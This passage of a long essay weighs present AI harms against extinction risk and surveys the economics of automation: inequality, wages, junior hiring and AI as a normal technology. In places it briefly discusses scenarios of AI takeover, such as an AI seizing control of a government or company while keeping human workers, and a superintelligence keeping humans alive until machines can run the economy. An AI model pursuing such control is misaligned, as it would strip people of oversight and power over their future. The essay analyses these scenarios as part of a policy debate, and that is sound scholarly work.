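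A better objection is that the calculation uses the size of the risk, when priorities should depend on how much the work would reduce it. If a research programme lowered a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction by 1% of its value, it would save 80,000 lives on average. If it lowered the chance by one in a billion in absolute terms, it would save eight. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth, and Loi and colleagues are right that surveys of AI researchers collect personal judgements, not observed frequencies. The expected-value argument therefore shows that a small chance of extinction can deserve a lot of work, but not that any particular programme is worth pursuing.

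### Claims in justice

Loi and colleagues see a deeper fault in these calculations, which treat people's rights as quantities. On a rights-based view, a company may not violate someone's basic rights merely because the benefits elsewhere are large enough. If a court keeps a defendant in jail because of an unfair score, the defendant has a complaint against the court that even a large benefit to future generations wouldn't answer.

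This argument holds under any forecast. Even if superintelligence were two years away, the court would still owe the defendant a fair hearing. But the argument is more convincing as a demand on whoever is causing the harm than as a guide to dividing up research. A scientist who studies how an AI might escape human control isn't violating the defendant's rights, even if studying risk scores would have helped the defendant more.

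People who worry about extinction can also appeal to justice. The people whom present systems harm most would die too, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk. Lazar and colleagues raised a related question when they asked whether there is a democratic majority anywhere for building "god-like" AI. A company that exposes everyone to even a small chance of death for its own profit seems to wrong them in much the same way as a company that sells a biased product, but on a larger scale.

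### Whether the danger can wait

Researchers can also measure and correct many present harms. The companies that Buolamwini and Gebru criticised cut their error rates within about a year. Researchers who work on superintelligence can't yet show results of this kind, because nobody has a superintelligence to test.

That is a good reason to expect quicker results from work on present systems. But people sometimes have to prepare for a problem before they can measure it, and how long they can safely wait depends on the speed of takeoff. Some research helps with both present harms and extinction risk. Richards and colleagues supported work on detecting manipulation by AI, for example, because it is useful now whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

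Lazar and colleagues tried to infer a forecast from the behaviour of the people who signed the extinction statement. They argued that if the executives who signed it thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, those executives should have shut down their data centres and handed everything over to governments. Because the executives had not done this, Lazar and colleagues thought most signatories probably believed that runaway AI was some way off and would take a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. They concluded that more urgent risks should come first.

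Neither step is secure. An executive who expects rivals to carry on may think that stopping alone would achieve nothing, whether or not this is a good excuse. And an advance that nobody can anticipate could still happen soon.

Richards and colleagues gave a more specific reason to expect warning. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep them alive until machines could run mines, factories and shipping on their own. Because robotics progresses more slowly than software, takeoff would be gradual, at least in the physical world. Fully automating the economy would take a long time, and people would have many chances to see the danger and intervene.

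Those checkpoints would be useful, but mainly against an AI that tries to operate without humans. An AI could take control of a government or a company and keep its human workers. Kokotajlo's point of no return could come this way, years before robots ran the mines. The argument is a better reason to doubt sudden extinction than to doubt a permanent loss of control.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, based his case on the historical record instead. He argued that the intelligence explosion had not begun sixty years after Good described it, that people had devised every major advance in AI methods from 2023 to 2025, and that costs were rising while gains shrank. He thought unemployment and concentrated power deserved attention first because they were observable.

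His graphs don't support this as well as he thought. One shows progress in AI as a smooth line without any sudden acceleration, but he drew the line by using a scaling law to convert growth in training computation into expected performance, so it would have been smooth whatever happened. Another shows that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. A model that already answers nearly nine questions in ten correctly can't gain another 16 points, so the gains would have shrunk even if ability had kept rising quickly.

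Even a truly smooth record of progress would be evidence only against a discontinuity. Christiano expected smooth progress and still thought it would transform the world. An argument based on what nobody had observed by November 2025 also needs to be rechecked every few months.

### Whose interests it serves

The executives who signed the extinction statement run the companies building the technology. Lazar and colleagues suspected them of wanting "to both profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters", and thought the rules the executives proposed would entrench their own firms. Loi and colleagues added that a distant catastrophe costs a company nothing, because either AI stays under control and the profits continue, or it doesn't and nobody is left to care about profits. Rules on bias, copyright or working conditions, by contrast, would cost companies money immediately.

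This suggests that companies will prefer talking about extinction to paying their workers more. It doesn't show that they are wrong about extinction, and many of the other signatories had nothing to sell. Companies also don't usually advertise the dangers of their products. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that tobacco and energy firms played them down. They also cited a whistleblower complaint that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he also has an interest in the debate.

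Whether fear of extinction helps large firms depends on the rules it leads to. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because he thought it might burden the state's AI companies. That bill would hardly have helped them, but a ban on publishing models for anyone to download might. Richards and colleagues gave such a ban as an example of a real conflict, because it could keep a dangerous system from spreading but would also make it harder for outsiders to inspect models or compete with the companies that own them.

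### Institutions that help with both

A more conciliatory argument is that governments can reduce both kinds of risk by learning to control the AI they already have. Lazar and colleagues asked why anyone should trust people to handle future AI if they won't do the hard work of handling today's. They also thought a "rogue human" using AI would become dangerous long before a rogue AI did. Loi and colleagues described how violations of human rights could weaken democracy and leave governments unable to cooperate against any existential threat. They considered this scenario about as plausible as a catastrophe caused by an AI with bad aims, but conceded that showing this would take more research.

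Swoboda and colleagues wrote out an ambitious version, roughly as follows:

1. AI can threaten humanity's survival only if people are careless, ignorant or malicious in building, using or regulating it.
2. So people can reduce the threat by preventing those failings.
3. They have good reasons to prevent them anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on studying takeovers by superintelligent AI.

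They found the last step weak because knowing which failings matter most requires studying how a takeover might happen. They also questioned the first step, since many research groups could each act reasonably and still produce something dangerous when others combine their results. One can call that a failing too, but counting every possible accident as a human failing makes the first step nearly trivial. Finally, people usually learn to regulate a technology by making mistakes, but they may get only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligence.

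These objections do not refute the modest version. An agency that can inspect a hiring system, or make a company disclose its training data, would be better prepared to inspect a more dangerous model. But building such an agency takes time. Crawford and Calo asked for systematic studies of AI's social effects in 2016, and in 2025 AlgorithmWatch was still developing tools for assessing the effects on basic rights. Davidson's median estimate for the length of takeoff is about three years. If he is right, reforms that start with today's harms may not be ready when they matter most, so a government would have to work on the later risks at the same time.

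### Testing the diversion claim

Many critics believe that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. In June 2023, *Nature*'s editors told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on judging risks in public debate, quotes and examines this line. For a long time, neither side gave much evidence for its view on whether talk of extinction has this effect.

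Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Except for a control group, which saw no headlines, each participant saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

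The table gives the change in average rating among people who saw the extinction headlines. A dash means the researchers reported no such result for that experiment.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
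| Immediate harm would matter (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three or four of them would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so they corrected for this. After the correction, only the two changes in the first row and the +0.18 in the second row were statistically significant. The headlines made people more worried about existential harm and, at least in the first experiment, about immediate harm.

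Only the drop of 0.42 in May supports the diversion claim, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The larger experiment in June found a small rise instead, and judging from its figures, any true drop was probably smaller than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. Participants in every group of that experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

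This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treated it as proof that the diversion claim is false. Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

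Her caution is justified, because someone filling in a survey can raise both ratings without having to choose between them. A foundation with $10 million can't give all of it to two causes, and a parliament has limited time for debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI as human, still described the dispute as contested in September 2026, and listed funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the matters the experiments don't settle.

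The evidence on law is mildly reassuring. Swoboda and colleagues noted that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as more extreme risks. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk but signed several on deepfakes and other current problems. Britain's AI Safety Summit, however, concentrated on extreme risks. These examples can refute the claim that politicians ignored present harms, but they can't show that the extinction statement had no effect, because nobody knows what politicians would have done without it.

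Loi and colleagues wrote that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research, citing a 2023 LessWrong post. They gave no total for spending on present harms, so the figure can't show that money moved from one to the other. They also claimed that research on long-term existential risk can take up a substantial part of the funding for alignment (research on giving AI the right aims). They based this on a reading of job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025, which shows whom the two companies wanted to hire that month but not what anyone spent.

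Some funders supported work on AI's current harms instead. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million to such work, though they didn't say over how long. The Ford Foundation had given DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021, and another $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. Ford's annual support therefore rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 shortly after the pause letter and the extinction statement. The fear of extinction evidently didn't stop these funders from supporting critics of that fear, although they might have given more without it.

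It also matters whether diversion means a smaller share of attention or a smaller amount. If present harms get 90% of the attention paid to AI's dangers, and the total then doubles while their share falls to 60%, they get a third more attention than before. News coverage may well work like this, because a frightening story can bring in readers who had no interest in AI. Researchers' time is harder to expand because training a new specialist takes years, so in the short run each researcher who moves to extinction risk leaves a gap in work on present harms. None of the evidence on either side includes a count of how many have moved.

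Warning about extinction may not be a very effective way to win attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings hadn't produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the danger to their own lives. Based on message tests with 1,063 people, they recommended talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. By their account, even campaigners who care most about extinction should talk more about present harms.

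### What "near-term" and "long-term" hide

Several of these disputes look less like a choice between two camps once one asks what is supposed to be near. Prunkl and Whittlestone found that people use "near-term" and "long-term" for four different things: how advanced the AI is, when its effects occur, how certain they are and how extreme they are. All four are matters of degree. Applied to dangers from this debate, the distinctions give something like this:

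| Danger | AI required | When the effects occur | Certainty | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair risk scores in court | Already in use | Now | Well documented | Many defendants |
| Permanent loss of privacy | Already in use | Over decades | Uncertain | Whole societies |
| A terrorist's AI-designed disease | Somewhat better | Perhaps soon | Uncertain | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Takeover by superintelligence | Far better | Unknown | Very uncertain | Everyone |

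The two middle rows fit neither camp. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected the lasting effects of systems that already exist or soon will, partly because the usual labels don't cover them. For example, injustice from today's algorithms might become impossible to reverse, and products that rely on large amounts of data might change what people expect to keep private.

They advised researchers to say which of the four they mean and what they are assuming. This would have helped in 2023, when Lazar and colleagues offered the example of a rogue human as a reason to worry less about extinction. Such a person could kill a great many people with fairly modest AI, so the example describes an extreme risk. Even with clearer terms, people who agree about every row of the table may still disagree about whom to help first.

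### Risks that accumulate

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, tried to join the two sides in a different way, by arguing that present harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. She called the usual scenario, a sudden event such as a superintelligence seizing control, "decisive". In an "accumulative" catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken a society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

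Her example is set in 2040 and involves no superintelligence. Deepfakes have left people unable to agree on basic facts. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks for attacking power grids, and surveillance makes citizens afraid to speak. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments can't restore order because nobody believes what they say, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

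A society that is losing resilience resembles Yudkowsky's nuclear pile, with failures in place of neutrons. Distrust, poverty and fragile computer networks would each slightly raise the average number of further failures that one failure causes. None of them looks existential alone, and the danger rises steeply only as that average approaches 1.

Kasirzadeh considered the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future for good. She replied that the world is now far more tightly connected, and cited the COVID-19 pandemic, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that disruption can spread quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Another objection was that nobody can track so many interacting harms. She answered that this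 was a reason to build better monitoring and run simulations, which is sensible but leaves the probability of such a catastrophe unknown.

She recommended different precautions for each kind of risk, and governments could adopt both. She wanted central controls like those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of the most advanced AI, to prevent a decisive catastrophe. She also wanted regulators in each sector to share data to prevent an accumulative one, much as financial regulators watch for risks that spread from bank to bank.

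The accumulative argument works whether or not AI levels off near human ability, since none of the disruptions requires AI smarter than people. But the disruptions need time to build up, and a fast takeoff might happen before they caused a crisis. The argument also covers only some of the harms that advocates of fairness care about. Kasirzadeh herself notes that not every social harm has existential implications. A program that misjudges the sex of darker-skinned women is unlikely to threaten civilisation, but the company that sells it still has a duty to those women to improve it.

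## 2022 to 2026: Inequality when machines work about as well as people

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, automation destroys many jobs and a tiny minority ends up owning most of the world's wealth, although no AI is smarter than people. Economists have worked out how something like this could happen: a machine that does a job about as well as a person competes with that person for work, and the machine's owner keeps what it earns. If AI levelled off near human ability, many people might be unable to find paid work, even though there would be no superintelligence to fear.

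### The Turing trap

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether people could tell a machine's answers to questions from a person's. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that researchers and firms have since put too much effort into imitating people. He distinguished automation, in which a machine replaces a worker, from augmentation, in which it helps a worker do something new. An employer will pay far more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. Jet engines let each pilot carry many more passengers, and demand for flights grew so much that airlines needed more pilots.

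Automation also makes a country richer on average, but it changes who has power. An employer who needs what a worker knows has to pay her and listen to her, because nobody else can own the knowledge in her head. Once a company has the same knowledge in a model, it can do without her. A government could tax the owners of the machines and share out the money, but the people living on that money would have little power to stop the owners ending the arrangement later. This is the trap in Brynjolfsson's title. He compared it with free trade, where economists proposed that the winners should compensate the losers, but the winners gained power and broke the bargain.

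Brynjolfsson thought researchers, managers and governments all found the trap tempting. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know those abilities are possible. Managers find it easier to swap a machine for a worker than to redesign a business. Governments tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021, the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. He proposed taxing wages and capital equally, or even taxing wages more lightly. He also wanted governments to pay for training, which firms neglect because trained workers can leave for a competitor.

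These remedies assume that people still have something to add. This was a safe assumption in 2022, because Brynjolfsson and two colleagues had examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. But if AI matched people at everything and cost less, firms would prefer it even under a neutral tax system. Augmentation can also eliminate jobs. If a tool lets one person do the work of two, employment in that job halves unless customers buy more, and demand doesn't always grow as it did for air travel. The warning about power, however, doesn't depend on the speed of takeoff, and it becomes more serious as machines take over more tasks.

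### Acemoglu's calculation

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to take over rather few tasks in the near future. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper he first circulated in 2024, used a simple rule:

gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If a task accounts for 1% of the economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy's costs fall by 0.1%. The total saving is the sum of these reductions across all affected tasks.

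Acemoglu set out his inputs in an op-ed, *Don’t Believe the AI Hype*. Studies of writing tasks and customer service suggested that AI cuts labour costs by 27% on average. Labour makes up only part of the cost of a task, so the overall saving was 14.4%. He estimated that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks. The gain over ten years is then

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or 0.66%, which is about 0.06% a year. This is the gain in total factor productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Output would grow somewhat more, because AI also attracts investment.

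Acemoglu's low figure comes from assuming that AI will do little more than it could in the early 2020s, not from the rule itself. If AI affected 20% of tasks, the point from which Davidson measures takeoff, and halved their cost, the same multiplication would give 10%. Acemoglu also left out gains from new products and from AI that does research. His estimate is therefore a reasonable account of what early chatbots might do for an economy, but it is of little use for predicting the effects of machines that match people at most work.

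Even a small gain in productivity can widen inequality if most of it goes to a few people. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2021) argued in *Uneven Growth* that automation widens inequality by raising the incomes of people who own capital.

### When wages rise and then fall

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ranked tasks by how much computation they require. As computing power grows, machines take over increasingly complex tasks, and people do those that remain. They found that if the supply of workers and machines is fixed, wages first rise as automation spreads and then fall.

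A simplified example shows why. Suppose there are ten machines for every worker, and a machine and a worker are equally good at any automated task. Output is the geometric mean of the work done on all tasks, so a shortage of work on any task holds back the whole economy. If machines do a share *a* of the tasks, the wage, compared with its level before automation, is

wage = (10 × (1 − *a*) / *a*)^*a*

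| Share of tasks automated | Wage | Output per worker | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 20% | 2.1 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 6.3 | 50% |
| 80% | 2.1 | 10.4 | 20% |
| 91% | 1.0 | 11.0 | 9% |

At first, wages rise because machines free people to concentrate on the tasks that only they can do, and human work limits output. Later, wages fall as too many workers compete for too few remaining tasks. Once machines can do 91% of the work, the economy is eleven times richer, but wages are back where they started. A worker then earns the same as a machine, and further automation changes nothing because people and machines are already interchangeable.

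More machines can raise wages as long as people still do some of the tasks. With a thousand machines per worker and people still doing 10% of tasks, the wage in this example would be about 69. If machines could do every task, the wage would be 1, however many machines there were. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek describes this as a race between automation, which tends to lower wages, and capital accumulation, which raises them. If automation is fast enough, wages can fall even if it never becomes complete.

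In Korinek and Suh's model, machines can eventually do every human task if there is a limit to how complex those tasks can be; otherwise, people always keep some tasks. Korinek and Suh considered two scenarios with such a limit, one in which machines can do everything within 20 years and one in which they can do so within 5. They took these timelines from the range given by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

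In their model, it matters a great deal exactly where a human-level plateau falls. If AI levelled off while still slightly worse than people at a tenth of all tasks, workers might eventually become rich, but if it matched people at every task, most would have to live on something other than wages. People might still do some tasks because customers want a person, as many would with a priest or a nurse, but nobody knows how much of the economy those tasks would make up.

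### Fast growth without smarter machines

The economy could also change quickly even if AI ability levelled off. Workers have traditionally received about two-thirds of income and owners of capital about one-third. In such an economy, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only about 26%, because 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. If machines can do all the work, including building more machines, doubling their number doubles output, as long as there is enough energy, land and raw material.

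Growth then depends on how quickly a machine pays for itself. Suppose it earns back its cost in one year and its owner spends half the income on more machines. Ignoring wear, the number of machines grows by 50% a year, and output doubles about every 21 months. That is far above the 19% annual growth that Christiano's "slow" takeoff requires, even though the machines have not become smarter. If a machine takes ten years to pay for itself, growth is 5% a year and doubling takes 14 years. Software copies can multiply much faster than robots, but an economy needs both, so physical bottlenecks like those Thorstad described would probably determine how fast output grows.

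### Young workers since ChatGPT

AI hasn't yet caused mass unemployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and total employment. But demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24%. Most of the debate is now about people starting their careers.

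The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the American payroll company ADP. It follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month, and divides occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could do. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

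The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because of layoffs. Base pay hardly changed. The researchers also used data on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to distinguish occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work alongside it. Young people's employment fell in the first group but did not clearly fall in the second. This fits the distinction in *The Turing Trap*, though Brynjolfsson was testing his own idea.

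AI-exposed occupations also differ from others in many ways, so Brynjolfsson and his colleagues checked how much of the gap remained after accounting for other explanations. These figures compare the growth of young people's employment in the most and least exposed fifths:

| Accounting for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
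| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

The last figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But AI may be best at the knowledge that universities teach. If so, removing the effect of education also removes part of the effect of AI. A more serious problem is that a large government survey showed a gap of only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, while the ADP records showed 13. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services and disagreed most for education, health and public administration. The gap in the whole American economy may therefore be much smaller than 19%, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused it.

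Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, blamed remote work instead. New employees learn from the people around them and are harder to supervise from a distance, so a firm whose staff work at home has reason to hire experienced people. The two explanations are hard to separate because the jobs that people can do at home are mostly the ones that AI can help with. Lambert and Schindler collected records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Taken separately, a difference of two standard deviations in an occupation's exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank and was often undetectable.

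They also found that, among firms and regions with similar mixes of occupations, those offering more remote work in 2021 and 2022 hired relatively fewer juniors afterwards. The timing of the decline gives their view some support. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared.

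Brynjolfsson and his colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the ADP records and still found that exposure to AI predicted less junior hiring. They also found the gap in jobs that people can't do at home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The two teams define "junior" differently, one by age and the other by position and career history, and they cover different firms. Remote work doesn't easily explain why the gap kept widening into 2026. But hiring also weakened before firms could use ChatGPT, which is hard to attribute to AI. Both may have contributed, and nobody has yet measured how much each did.

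In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the monthly survey behind the official American figures to study unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. They thought this was the first summer in which firms were using AI widely enough for an effect to show. New graduates always push the unemployment rate up in summer, so Fairlie and Wu compared it with the same months in the four previous years. The rate was 7.3%, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr. In earlier summers since 2022 it ranged from 6.3% to 7.8%, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*.

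Unemployment among young graduates also did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added almost two percentage points to the rate, but this wider measure showed no significant rise in 2026 either. Fairlie and Wu did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations suited to remote work.

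This contradicts the payroll study less directly than it seems to. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a café counts as employed, but still adds to the gap between exposed and other occupations. In the ADP records, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses. The survey also includes fairly few people of that age in any one occupation, so it could easily miss a moderate effect. Fairlie and Wu's result does rule out the sudden jump in graduate unemployment that some business leaders had predicted for that summer.

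### Who owns the machines

None of this evidence comes from an economy in which machines can do everything. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considered what would happen in one in their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published on 29 December 2025. They revisited the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality will keep growing unless governments redistribute wealth, and thought he was wrong about the past but probably right about the future.

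They argue that capital accumulation corrected itself in the past. When a country had many machines and few workers to run them, each additional machine earned its owner less and each worker earned more. Full automation would break this link because machines could run other machines, and the share of income going to owners would rise from about one-third towards 100%.

Trammell and Patel gave several reasons why wealth might then become ever more concentrated. Rich investors can buy into private AI companies that were closed to ordinary retirement accounts when the essay appeared. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import capital and know-how that make their workers more productive. And if AI made the world more stable, or let people control their fortunes more tightly after death, the upheavals that used to break up large fortunes might stop. They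 concluded that, unless the rich became extraordinarily generous, a global and highly progressive tax on capital would be "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality.

Full automation wouldn't by itself make inequality grow without limit. If every family earned the same return and saved the same share of its income, the ratio between rich and poor would stay fixed at today's level of wealth inequality, which is much greater than wage inequality. The ratio grows only if the rich earn higher returns or save a larger share of their income. If one family's fortune grows by 7% a year and another's by 5%, the ratio between them multiplies by about 6.6 in a century and 44 in two. The argument that inequality would grow without limit therefore depends on differences in returns and saving persisting for generations, with no wages to offset them.

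The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, examined the essay's claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a global capital tax is then the only remedy. He thought it was easy to lose track of the separate questions involved, such as how readily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. The answer to the last question changes with full automation. Economists often oppose taxes on capital because workers with fewer machines earn less. In the example above, with 80% of tasks automated, doubling the number of machines raises wages by 74%, so a tax that prevented this would hurt workers badly. Once machines can do everything, adding more no longer raises wages, and this objection is much weaker. The tax could still slow growth and leave less to share out.

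Others start from what people without work would need. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, derived a condition under which all national income would go to owners of capital, and favoured a tax-funded basic income. A basic income could keep everyone comfortable while the largest fortunes kept growing, whereas Trammell and Patel's tax is meant to limit those fortunes. That tax could fund the basic income. Brynjolfsson's worry about bargaining power applies to both policies, which is a reason to adopt them while most voters' work is still needed.

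In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated key assumptions. One assumption behind all of these remedies is that people will still own the machines and that governments will still be able to tax them. If the AI systems took control, as Karnofsky feared, it wouldn't matter which people held the shares.

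## 2025: AI as normal technology

Trammell and Patel asked what would happen once machines could do all the work. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI's full economic effects will take decades to arrive, however quickly AI itself improves. They made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. It is the fullest statement of the gradual view, and it also proposes a programme of government policy.

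Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which changed the world a great deal. They reject a fast takeoff but accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Interest in their essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. They explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that they found this strange. They expect even fast-improving AI to have slow effects, so they don't treat a weak new model as support for their view or a breakthrough as evidence against it.

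This gradualism is much slower than Christiano's or Davidson's. Electricity never made world output double in four years, so if AI follows the same course, there may be no takeoff by Christiano's measure.

### Four stages with separate speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effects on society into four stages. The examples in this table come from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

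| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas; chips are scarce and costly |
| Products | An AI code editor | AI is unreliable where mistakes are expensive; much knowledge isn't written down |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People take time to change their habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Firms, laws and social norms have to change |

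Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the second stage with AlphaZero, a game-playing program that taught itself chess in hours. Driverless cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better driving allowed developers to collect better data, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't let cars learn by crashing. Good test results can also hide a product's faults. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis.

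People may use a product very little even after it works. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The essay's main example of the last stage is the electrification of factories. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Installing electric power didn't make factories much more efficient. The large gains came later, when owners rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so each industry had to experiment.

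Suppose, for illustration, that it takes two years to develop a method, three to build a product, five for early adoption and fifteen for adaptation. These delays add up to 25 years. If AI could invent new methods instantly, the total would fall only to 23 years. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument would hold even if AI research sped up greatly.

The sum assumes that the later stages stay the same length, but AI might shorten them too. An AI that writes good software would help firms develop products faster. A new firm that starts with AI workers has no existing operations to reorganise, and an AI that can do a whole job may require less reorganisation than a tool that does part of it. Regulators, customers and the need for unwritten knowledge would still slow such a firm down, probably more in medicine than in software.

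### Adoption in 2026

The adoption figures for 2026 mostly fit the theory. The share of American firms using AI, as measured by the same US Census question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August. At that pace, it would take almost five years to reach half of all firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, also from August, 37% of firms reported that AI had any effect on their earnings, the same share as a year before. But the share of large firms expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, rose from 27% to 40%.

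If firms have adopted AI but not yet reorganized around it, one would expect more use without more profit, as with factories that installed electric motors before changing their layout. There are also other possible explanations. Competition may force firms to pass their savings on to customers, so productivity could rise while earnings stay flat. The effect on earnings may also have grown among the 37% of firms that report one. And the Census figure counts a firm that uses AI for an occasional advertisement the same as one that has reorganized around it.

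These figures are evidence against the expectation that AI would have transformed the economy by now. They are little evidence for or against a later fast takeoff, since Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth until shortly before the end.

People also disagree about how to read adoption figures. Those who think AI is spreading at record speed often point out that ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that access isn't the same as use. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. But they also report that use of these models rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to use them. So some barriers to adoption are just awkward product design, which a company can fix very quickly.

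### Intelligence, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor think that debates about superintelligence should focus on power instead of intelligence, because power is what matters for safety. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is, in their view, another such tool, and people become more capable as the AI they use improves. They see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people working with AI.

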